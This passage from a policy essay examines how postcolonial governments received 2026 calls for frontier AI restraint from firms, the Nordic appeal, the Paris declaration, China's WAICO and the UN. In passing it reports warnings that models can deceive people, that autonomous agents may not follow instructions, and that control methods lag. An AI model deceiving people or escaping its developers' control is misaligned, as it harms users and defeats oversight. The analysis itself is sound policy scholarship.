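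The delay has some value as a signal, because Anthropic slowed down alone after experts had explained the July statement by saying that no company could credibly do so without losing ground to less cautious rivals. On its face, the pause in general release also treats customers in Lagos and Ohio alike, which the American order of June did not.

But the sacrifice was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Outsiders also can't see the original schedule, and companies postpone projects for many reasons. In Quek's experiment on Americans, most kinds of low-cost signals were no more credible than costless ones.

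In the worked example, restraint was much less persuasive if a self-interested company would often show it too, and a six-week delay seems easy for such a company to copy. The delay would be a stronger signal if it had lasted long enough for a rival to overtake Anthropic, or if outside inspectors had confirmed what Anthropic gave up. The delay came almost ten weeks after ministers spoke at the United Nations, so it cannot explain what they said there.

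### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, found the companies' warnings persuasive. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported the remark on 16 September, and also that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad. Five days later he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

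The leaders who signed it made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
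- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The signatories also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They named no sum of money, supplier or deadline, so the offer was much vaguer than the ozone fund. Still, Kenya could later object to a chip quota by quoting this clause from a text that Germany and Canada had signed.

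The appeal does not ask anyone to pause or slow down. Støre came closest in the accompanying press release, when he said the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people could keep control of them. A government could therefore sign the appeal and still oppose what Amodei was asking for.

The Nordic leaders relied on the same evidence as the companies. They mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), referred to the heads of the largest American AI companies. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa thus endorsed a text that relied partly on warnings from executives such as Amodei and Altman.

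A new messenger can make a difference without adding any evidence. Suppose an official in Nairobi thinks that Norway is only 20 per cent likely to be asking for its own gain, and that Støre has only passed on what he heard from the companies. With the earlier invented numbers, the official's belief in the danger is still about 0.34, but their estimate of the chance that the proposed control is meant to exclude Kenya falls from 0.73, when an American company asks, to 0.24. Norway has some interest of its own, because its state investment fund owns large stakes in American technology companies, but neither Norway nor Finland ran an empire in Africa or Asia.

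### Who signed

The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed in person, as did Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Bahrain and the Emirates, both under British protection until 1971, signed through their foreign ministers. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan were absent.

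The day after the launch, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but the United States and China still had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

Leaders who did not sign the appeal did not necessarily reject it. Støre and Stubb gathered the first names within days, partly through personal contacts, so the launch list may reflect whom they reached more than who agreed with them. The appeal stayed open to other leaders, so a continued absence is more informative than an absence at launch. Even then, a government may not want to add its name to another government's text.

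### The BRICS declaration and the G20 principles

The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi about a week before the Nordic launch. Their declaration called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, particularly for the global South, and promised training in digital skills. According to MK, it acknowledged risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development. China's president, Xi Jinping, offered cooperation on open-source models at the meeting.

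The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) contrasted Western fear with the hope in developing countries that AI would let them skip stages of technological development. Governments can hold both views. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed the Nordic appeal a week later.

Rich countries have also supported texts with different emphases. In early September the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on principles for emerging technologies that favour faster innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). G20 members Germany, Canada and Australia signed the appeal within three weeks. Endorsing a text about growth is no more evidence of India's view of catastrophic risk than of Germany's.

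### What ministers said at the United Nations

The speeches of 22 to 24 September are better evidence than signatures, because each government chose its own words. The table codes seven speeches on three points, using the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote. "Silent" means that the speaker does not mention the point in the quoted passages, but may have done so elsewhere.

| State and speaker | Does the speaker accept the danger? | Does the speaker suspect the motive? | What does the speaker ask for? |
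|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Ishaq Dar | Yes, enough to take pacing seriously | Yes, fears that pacing will become gatekeeping | Pacing that a few countries or companies do not control |
| Nigeria, Kashim Shettima | In part: AI could "wage war", but risk talk is "paranoia" | Silent | Freedom to use AI in health, education, farming and government |
| India, S. Jaishankar | Silent | Silent | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
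| Barbados, Mia Mottley | Silent, beyond saying that AI will affect every state | Silent | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |
| South Africa, Ronald Lamola | Silent, but his president had signed the appeal | Silent | An African role in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Bangladesh, Tarique Rahman | Silent | Silent | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
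| DR Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka | Silent | Silent | A fund for building capacity, and a UN dialogue on AI |

Only Dar voiced suspicion of the people asking for restraint, which he did by warning about what pacing might become. He was also the only one of the seven to speak at the Security Council meeting where Altman and Amodei spoke. The companies' involvement may have made his language harsher, but Pakistan's objection predated their appeals.

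In his refusal, Shettima accused the people worried about AI of paranoia, which is a charge of bad judgement, not greed. He disagreed with them about the danger, so a more trusted messenger would not settle the matter without better evidence. Shettima was delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, and he did grant that AI could help to wage war. Nigeria had accepted at Bletchley Park that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, and had signed the more specific warning at Seoul. Either the government has changed its mind since 2024 or it keeps its stronger language for larger audiences.

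India's foreign minister, Jaishankar, said that AI would be part of India's partnership with the global South. His claim that each nation may shape its own "ecosystem" is compatible with almost any safety rule imposed on foreign companies, but it would conflict with chip quotas or a pause that stopped Indian companies from training larger models. He did not address whether AI is dangerous, so his position on testing is unclear.

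Mottley and Lamola asked for a share in writing the rules, the request most relevant to messenger legitimacy. They did not accuse anyone of lying, and a messenger everyone believed would still not satisfy them by bringing rules that were already written.

South Africa's two statements also show that a signature may be a poor guide to a government's position on AI rules. Ramaphosa's name was on the appeal on 21 September, and three days later Lamola told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake" in the rules. He linked this to the continent's minerals, as the Congolese prime minister had done the day before. The speeches alone do not indicate that South Africa was on the first list of signatories and Congo was not.

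The ministers' silence about motives in these speeches does not prove trust, because they seldom publicly accuse other governments of bad faith, especially governments that lend them money. Countries outside the group offer a useful comparison. Argentina's libertarian president, Javier Milei, did attack motives, and promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, the successor state to the Ottoman Empire, asked for a UN convention on AI, which would go further than the appeal his foreign minister had signed the day before.

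### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron's government launched its own declaration, signed by both governments and companies. It is more detailed than the Nordic appeal. The signatories named as risks the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the systems. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Developers promised to install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

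Some of the Paris text should appeal to states that only use foreign models. The policymakers recognised that laws should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This would matter to Ghana if an American model crippled a hospital network in Accra, but recognising the need for such laws creates no right to compensation. The signatories also hoped that AI would be "widely available to all" and that a network of safety institutes would share its methods across regions. They did not repeat the Nordic wording about the gap between countries.

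Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next morning Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). By then the drafters had also added "verification" to the urgent priorities. Corporate signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

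| State | Member of BRICS, which issued the New Delhi declaration | On the Nordic appeal's first list | On the Paris list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India, Indonesia | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya, Singapore | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |
| Nigeria, Pakistan | No | No | No |

Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Emirates all signed the call led by Finland and Norway in September but not the one led by France in November. European governments dropped out at about the same rate as the others. Three of the 11 European countries on the first Nordic list were on the Paris list, compared with two of the other nine. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of a messenger effect, even though France once ruled a large part of Africa and Finland did not. Denmark, Germany and Ireland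 have no colonial quarrel with France, so something else kept most governments off the list, perhaps the short notice or the stronger commitments. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of French colonial history.

Sierra Leone, a former British colony, signed alongside France, Britain and several American companies. The Emirates instead signed a different French text, joining dozens of countries in a declaration on protecting children from untested AI models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Its government was evidently willing to sign a French proposal. Child protection is also easier to support than measures against loss of control, because most governments already have laws on it and voters who care about it.

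### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact, with principles covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that self-improving AI had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

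Even if Britain is an honest broker between Washington and Beijing, it may not be one between rich and poor countries. It has a large AI industry by most countries' standards, and Google DeepMind is based in London. India and South Africa would have a say in the Compact as members of the G20. Kenya and Nigeria would be represented only through the African Union, which is also a member. Pakistan would have no seat and would again be given a text that others had written.

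Britain also puts an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. It is planning cybersecurity reviews and some legislation in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham has a reasonable argument for this order, because British law cannot reach a model that an American company trains in Texas. But a law that put strict testing duties on DeepMind would show Britain's commitment more convincingly than any declaration could.

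Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico reporting, lists the early difficulties as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. These have little to do with colonial memory.

### The messenger, the access clause or ties to Europe

If distrust of American companies were the main obstacle, the Nordic appeal should have won over governments that disliked hearing the same warning from Altman. Kenya and South Africa may be examples, but neither has had to respond to a company's own text. India, Nigeria and Pakistan did not join at the launch, even though the messengers were small countries without empires. The Paris figures also suggest that distrust was not the main obstacle. Both requests asked governments only for verbal support, so if a messenger's identity affects what governments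 say more than what they do, its effect should have been easiest to see in these cases.

The access clause cannot explain why Kenya signed and Nigeria did not, because both were offered the same clause. Lamola's speech suggests it may have been a condition for some signatories, and South Africa did not join the Paris declaration, which had no such clause. But access was the main theme of the New Delhi summit declaration in February, and neither South Africa nor Nigeria is on its list of signatories. A vague promise of access seems too weak to attract governments that have other reasons to stay away.

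Ties to Europe explain the first Nordic list better than the other two, mostly because they help explain whom Støre and Stubb could reach quickly. They do not explain the absence of large states such as Brazil and India, which were willing to sign texts with Europeans. Both joined a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the European Union, Kenya and Barbados at about the same time, and India had concluded a trade deal with the EU in January.

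Rivalry among would-be messengers may explain some of the remaining absences. France, Britain, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by the day after its launch, and each had, or was preparing, an AI forum of its own. Three of them signed the Paris text seven weeks later, when France was the host. A government that hopes to lead on a subject gains little from being the twenty-third signatory to someone else's appeal. This explanation does not fit Nigeria or Pakistan, which had no comparable forum. Their speeches remain the better guide to their positions, with Nigeria doubting the danger and Pakistan fearing the terms.

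The burden on each state fits the whole set of signatures better than any of these explanations. A testing duty on American companies places no burden on Kenya. It could eventually burden India if Indian companies came to build frontier models, but most of the small states that stayed away had no such prospect. The Manchester Compact should provide a clearer comparison in 2027, when Britain, a former imperial power, asks South Africa to accept principles much like those South Africa has already accepted from Finland and Norway. If South Africa refuses, the messenger will be a better explanation than it is now, unless the British text also drops the clause on access.

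## Other messengers: China, the United Nations and researchers from the South

Most of the people who asked for restraint on frontier AI in 2026 spoke for a Western government or an American company. China, the United Nations and researchers in Nairobi or Goa could make the request instead. A different messenger might persuade more governments, but might also change what they are asked to do.

### What local champions do to a norm

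In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya, an Indian-born scholar of international relations, used the term localisation for the process in which local actors adopt a foreign norm, combine it with beliefs their society already holds, and remove the parts that clash with those beliefs. Acharya thought this most likely when the norm has influential local supporters who are not seen as agents of outsiders, and when it leaves the main local rules in place.

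His evidence came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In 1990 Australia and Canada proposed an Asian version of Europe's security talks, but ASEAN's governments showed little enthusiasm. A network of Southeast Asian research institutes then reworked the idea. They kept the regular dialogue between rivals, dropped most of the formal European machinery and put ASEAN in charge. The governments founded the ASEAN Regional Forum on roughly those terms in 1994. Four years later Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed that members should be able to comment on one another's internal affairs when these affected the region. Nearly all the other governments refused because the proposal broke their rule of non-interference.

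Surin was as local a messenger as ASEAN could have had, so his failure shows that local standing is not enough to win acceptance for a norm that contradicts a stronger one. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that Southern champions will win more support for safety than Western ones, and that their version will emphasize development more and limits on technology less. Duties to test models should remain largely intact in that version. Limits on chips or model weights probably won't, because they conflict with the right to develop, which matters to India or Pakistan about as much as non-interference did to ASEAN.

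### China's offer

China presented its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The best publicity for WAICO was the American order of 12 June 2026 that took Anthropic's best models offline. Five days later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join WAICO. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the cheap or free Chinese models on offer with the G7's talks that week about giving "trusted partners" access to American ones.

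Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Ishaq Dar signed for Pakistan, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), two months before he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo, signed at the end of the month.

The fullest list of WAICO's members is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office in China that monitors Chinese standards. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Singapore. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries had signed.

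WAICO has three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Its agreement mentions mitigating risks and promoting safe AI, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models or withholding them from release. Signing a treaty that creates an organisation is a stronger form of uptake than endorsing a declaration, so these governments have taken a more formal step for access to AI than for safety, and they did not accept a norm about catastrophic risk by signing.

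A careful foreign ministry should suspect China's motives as much as America's. Free models win users for Chinese companies, and engineers who train on Chinese tools may go on buying them. SESEC, whose job is to promote European standards, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. China also restricts what other countries can get. It kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earth minerals that would have covered foreign goods containing traces of them, though it suspended the broadest of these a month later.

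China's promises are modest costly signals. President Xi Jinping offered 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of the more than 130 countries usually counted as the global South. Releasing model weights is a more convincing signal because China can't take them back, but this also means it can't recall a dangerous model.

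China could be a persuasive messenger for restraint because it has so much to gain from spreading its models. If it stopped releasing them for safety reasons, that would be a much more credible signal than the training places, because China would be giving up far more. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must stay safe and controllable, but almost any government selling AI would say the same.

Governments have backed different messengers, and some have backed more than one. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai and then signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September. Kazakhstan had also joined the American-led Pax Silica three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony. Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan signed in Shanghai but not the appeal at its launch, and Singapore did the reverse. India and Nigeria signed neither. India's rivalry with China is an easy explanation for its absence from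 a body based in Shanghai. Nigeria's absence is harder to explain. Distrust of foreign companies does not seem to be the reason, since Nigeria belongs to a commission on AI that includes executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. That commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

### Two resolutions in one Assembly

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China. Together they come closer than most episodes to showing how the same governments respond to rival messengers.

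| | American-led, 21 March 2024 | Chinese-led, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on building AI capacity |
| Sponsors | More than 120, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Adoption | Without a vote | Without a vote |
| On safety | Asks for testing and risk management before deployment, and for states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Endorses safe, secure and trustworthy AI in general terms |
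| On access | Asks states to help close the digital divide | Asks for training, aid and a fair, non-discriminatory business environment |
| Military AI | Left out | Left out |

The two texts and their lists of sponsors overlap considerably. The Chinese resolution attracted about twenty more sponsors, which might reflect greater trust in China. It might equally reflect the subject, since a text about receiving help has fewer opponents than one about rules, or the timing, since governments had had three more months to get used to the topic. The phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment was a mild complaint about American export controls that American diplomats could accept.

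China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses made the complaint much more directly than its 2024 resolution, and won only 78 votes, with the United States opposed. China was the messenger both times, so the difference in support came from the wording and the American attitude. Neither the Chinese nor the American resolution of 2024 mentions mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control, dangers that many of the same governments had acknowledged at Bletchley Park four months before the American resolution.

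### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has a stronger claim than any other messenger to ask states to adopt AI safety norms, because every state belongs to it. Chaudoin and Lim's respondents also trusted an international court more than they trusted Washington. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

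The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Much of the evidence would be familiar to anyone who had heard Bengio elsewhere, so the main change is in who presents it with him. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's preliminary report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lagged. The chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. Five researchers, including Virginia Dignum, who moderated a panel discussion on safety in Geneva, argued in Tech Policy Press that the report had not established the panel's independence.

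The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, over half from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones, and "safety" could mean anything from engineered pathogens to chatbots that harm children.

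Postcolonial governments mostly asked for the means to take part:

- Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", according to the transcript in United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. By this she meant that the countries with the computers decide which risks to measure and in which languages. She asked for shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue.
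- Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, said poorer economies could not even aspire to build AI as the big economies do, and wanted smaller, locally adapted systems (United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*).
- Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and South Africa's wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.
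- An adviser from the United Arab Emirates called respect for sovereignty probably the most important principle.

None of these requests rejects safety rules, but none prioritises catastrophic risk, which other speakers raised. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, and scientists warned that models had shown an ability to deceive people. The Universal Postal Union made one of the clearest statements about loss of control. Its delegate reported the panel's finding that there is no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow their instructions, and explained what this could mean for a parcel flagged by an automated customs system. Relating a general risk to the postal sector's own work resembles what Acharya calls localisation.

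According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs listed four areas where governments agreed: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in infrastructure and skills, the need to protect human rights and especially children, and the fact that nobody can govern AI alone. The list omits catastrophic risk and frontier models. A text that has to suit 163 delegations will lose whatever a few of them dislike, and the American delegation, which emphasised adoption and growth, was unlikely to help put frontier safety in. So the UN has the widest entitlement to speak of any messenger, but it can say less.

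Little of this was specific to former colonies of Western empires, as the complaints about language show. Bogantes Zamora said that models are often less safe in languages with little digital data. Latvia's delegate made the same complaint about Latvian, which has two million speakers, and added that small languages cost several times more to process.

Colonial history can also be used to argue for controls on AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered after every critical invention, citing the technology of the slave trade and gunpowder. He concluded that the world needed a governance framework to restrain "a few countries and private companies", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. Fourteen months later Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration alongside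 France, Britain and the American companies. Algeria's minister said at the same debate that Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies, which is also an argument for testing them first. The United States' representative, by contrast, dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'".

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Participants in a forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues said it is the last Dialogue the Assembly has mandated so far. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that the process will help other countries make their rules compatible but will not bind the United States or China.

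### Researchers and civil society in the South

Liz Orembo works at the institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a weapon. Deployment risks come from where people use it. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, and a welfare system may offer no appeal. The UN panel found cases in which machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

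Orembo argues that safety institutes test the model and assume that working courts, regulators and newspapers will deal with other risks. Where these are weak, a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm. She therefore wants African institutions that can produce their own evidence, perhaps through a shared institute under the African Union.

She calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate but disagrees with the order of priorities. The strength of her case depends on the risk. A bad translation harms patients at the clinic where it is used, and a test in London will miss it. An engineered pathogen would reach Nairobi wherever it was made, so a good test in London would protect Kenyans too, although a weak health system would leave them worse off if the test failed. The two agendas compete if Africa has only a few dozen people able to evaluate AI models, because those people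 can't do both jobs at once.

A different local case puts the catastrophic risks back in. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work, and six ways they could harm the South:

1. Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, as rich countries bring call centres and factories home.
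2. Armed conflicts could become much more destructive.
3. Authoritarian governments could become more repressive and harder to remove.
4. People could face manipulation on an unprecedented scale.
5. Dominant cultures could push others further aside.
6. Developers could lose control of the systems, with outcomes up to human extinction.

The first five could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Abungu and colleagues have linked the foreign worry to local ones, as localisation predicts, but have not dropped it. They also insist that general concern about AI is not enough, and that people who care about the South should try to influence how the most capable systems are developed.

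It is less clear whether the paper's five writers count as local messengers. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, and another of the five was an undergraduate at Strathmore University in Nairobi. But the two lead writers were then studying at Cambridge and Harvard, and a Canadian think tank published the paper. Someone who already suspected that AI safety was a Northern project could use those affiliations to dismiss the paper. That would be unfair, because the argument rests on the South's dependence on labour and exposure to war, not on the writers' affiliations.

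Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, present safety as a condition of development. Their example is a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost an estimated 2.4 per cent of a year's output. This should interest a finance minister more than a scenario about extinction. But the minister's staff would reject another of the paper's figures, which puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. That sum was nearer 0.15 per cent of the continent's output.

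The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI focuses less on catastrophe. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, launched it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 during the AI summit, with partners that include the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the first year: tests in many languages, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods and a study of AI in health care. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose report that her waters have broken can be translated from a local language as "thrown away water", so a chatbot may miss the emergency.

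### The same word for different norms

All these messengers say they want safe AI, but they mean different things by it.

| Messenger | What comes first | Place of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| China, through WAICO | Access and training | General references to safe AI |
| UN scientific panel | Evidence that keeps up with the technology | One finding among many |
| Postcolonial governments quoted from Geneva | Capacity and a share in writing standards | Absent from their requests |
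| Orembo | Harms from using AI where institutions are weak | Legitimate, but crowding out other risks |
| Abungu and colleagues | Jobs, war, repression, manipulation and culture | The sixth of six dangers, and the most extreme |
| Network launched in Delhi | Language, gender and health | Outside its first five projects |

Orembo and Aneja have their own message, and their credibility comes partly from that. A campaigner who hoped that either would carry the Bletchley Park warning to African and Asian governments would be disappointed, and would also be misusing them.

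Civil society groups can also make the norm stricter. Five coalitions that took part in Geneva, including the Global South Alliance, asked for bans or moratoria on some kinds of AI, such as systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) lists this demand alongside bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. The coalitions' request goes further than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

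The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission by one of the coalitions, proposes common but differentiated responsibilities as a ground norm for AI. This is a clear case of localisation, since it applies to AI a principle the South won in climate talks. The forum bases its case on the lasting damage that digital companies have done by extracting value from poorer countries. That damage can be estimated, at least roughly, so the principle suits the forum's problem better than it suits catastrophic risk.

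### Where this work has reached policy

The clearest effect so far is on institutions. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, with members from every region, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in September 2024, and the General Assembly created both within a year. Governments can choose to take part, but they are not required to do anything as a result.

Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI Mission said his team was discussing the Delhi network while it negotiated the AI companies' summit commitments, which include better testing in neglected languages. He hoped the network would help hold the companies to them. This is evidence that the network influenced a voluntary promise, though his team might well have asked for multilingual tests anyway, since India has 22 official languages.

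Kenya has joined the network of safety institutes and opened a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new AI applications under supervision. Orembo welcomes both steps but does not attribute either to research like hers. Her seat on the drafting committee gives her a way to influence the policy, which may yet adopt her distinction between model risks and deployment risks.

Aneja's guidelines for government purchasing could reach further up the ladder of uptake. A health ministry in Delhi or Nairobi that followed them might reject a cheap foreign model that had failed a test. But the ministry would probably test for mistranslated symptoms, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen might still pass.

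## Bargaining motives and offers of access in return for restraint

Postcolonial governments in Geneva mostly asked for practical benefits, such as training, computing power and a share in writing standards. A sceptic could conclude that the charge of technology denial is mainly a way to get more in return for agreement. On that reading, Pakistan's foreign minister could make the charge without believing that pacing is gatekeeping, as long as it made other governments uncomfortable enough to offer something.

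### Principles as a bargaining tool

Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap*, calls this rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments from shared principles to advance one's own interest. He wanted to explain why the European Union opened membership talks in 1998 with five countries in Central and Eastern Europe, although most members expected to lose money or influence. The candidates could not force the members to agree, since most candidates did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the Union, while its members did about 5 per cent of theirs with the whole region.

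Western European governments had always said that European integration was meant for all the continent's free peoples. The candidates for EU membership and their few supporters inside the EU kept quoting this, and reluctant members could not object openly without looking like hypocrites. On Schimmelfennig's account, the reluctant members stopped arguing without changing their minds.

The tactic works the same way whether or not the speaker believes in the principle, but the audience must have professed it. The political scientist Thomas Risse makes this point in *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs. Finland and Norway promised not to widen the gap in access to AI, so Kenya can hold them to that. President Trump rejects any global scheme to control AI, so Kenya has much less to hold him to.

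Sincere and strategic complaints about discrimination sound alike during a dispute, but a government's behavior may distinguish them once it gets what it asked for. If it objected to discrimination as such, it should keep objecting when the rule hurts only others, but if it objected to its own exclusion, it should stop and may even help enforce the rule.

### India joins the suppliers' side

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India the exemption it had sought from the group's trade rules. Since 1992 the group had refused most nuclear trade with any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless that state opened all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. India kept its weapons sites closed. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade anyway, and the United States spent three years persuading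 the other suppliers to allow it.

The suppliers listed seven Indian commitments, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008). India would:

- separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones;
- let the IAEA inspect the civil sites;
- sign an Additional Protocol, with its stricter inspection rules, for those sites;
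- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states that lacked it;
- run an effective system of export controls;
- follow the group's own guidelines;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to stop the production of bomb material.

In return, suppliers could sell India fuel, reactors and related equipment for the inspected sites, and the group's chair would consult India about changes to the guidelines. India gave up less than the long list suggests. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* pointed out that the protocol was largely symbolic because the weapons sites stayed closed. India had also already stopped testing.

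Six members, including Ireland, Austria and New Zealand, wanted trade to end if India tested again. Those three held out longest, but gave way after three days of American pressure and a reassuring statement from India's foreign minister. Ireland, a former colony that had started the campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was defending a general rule against an exception that Washington wanted.

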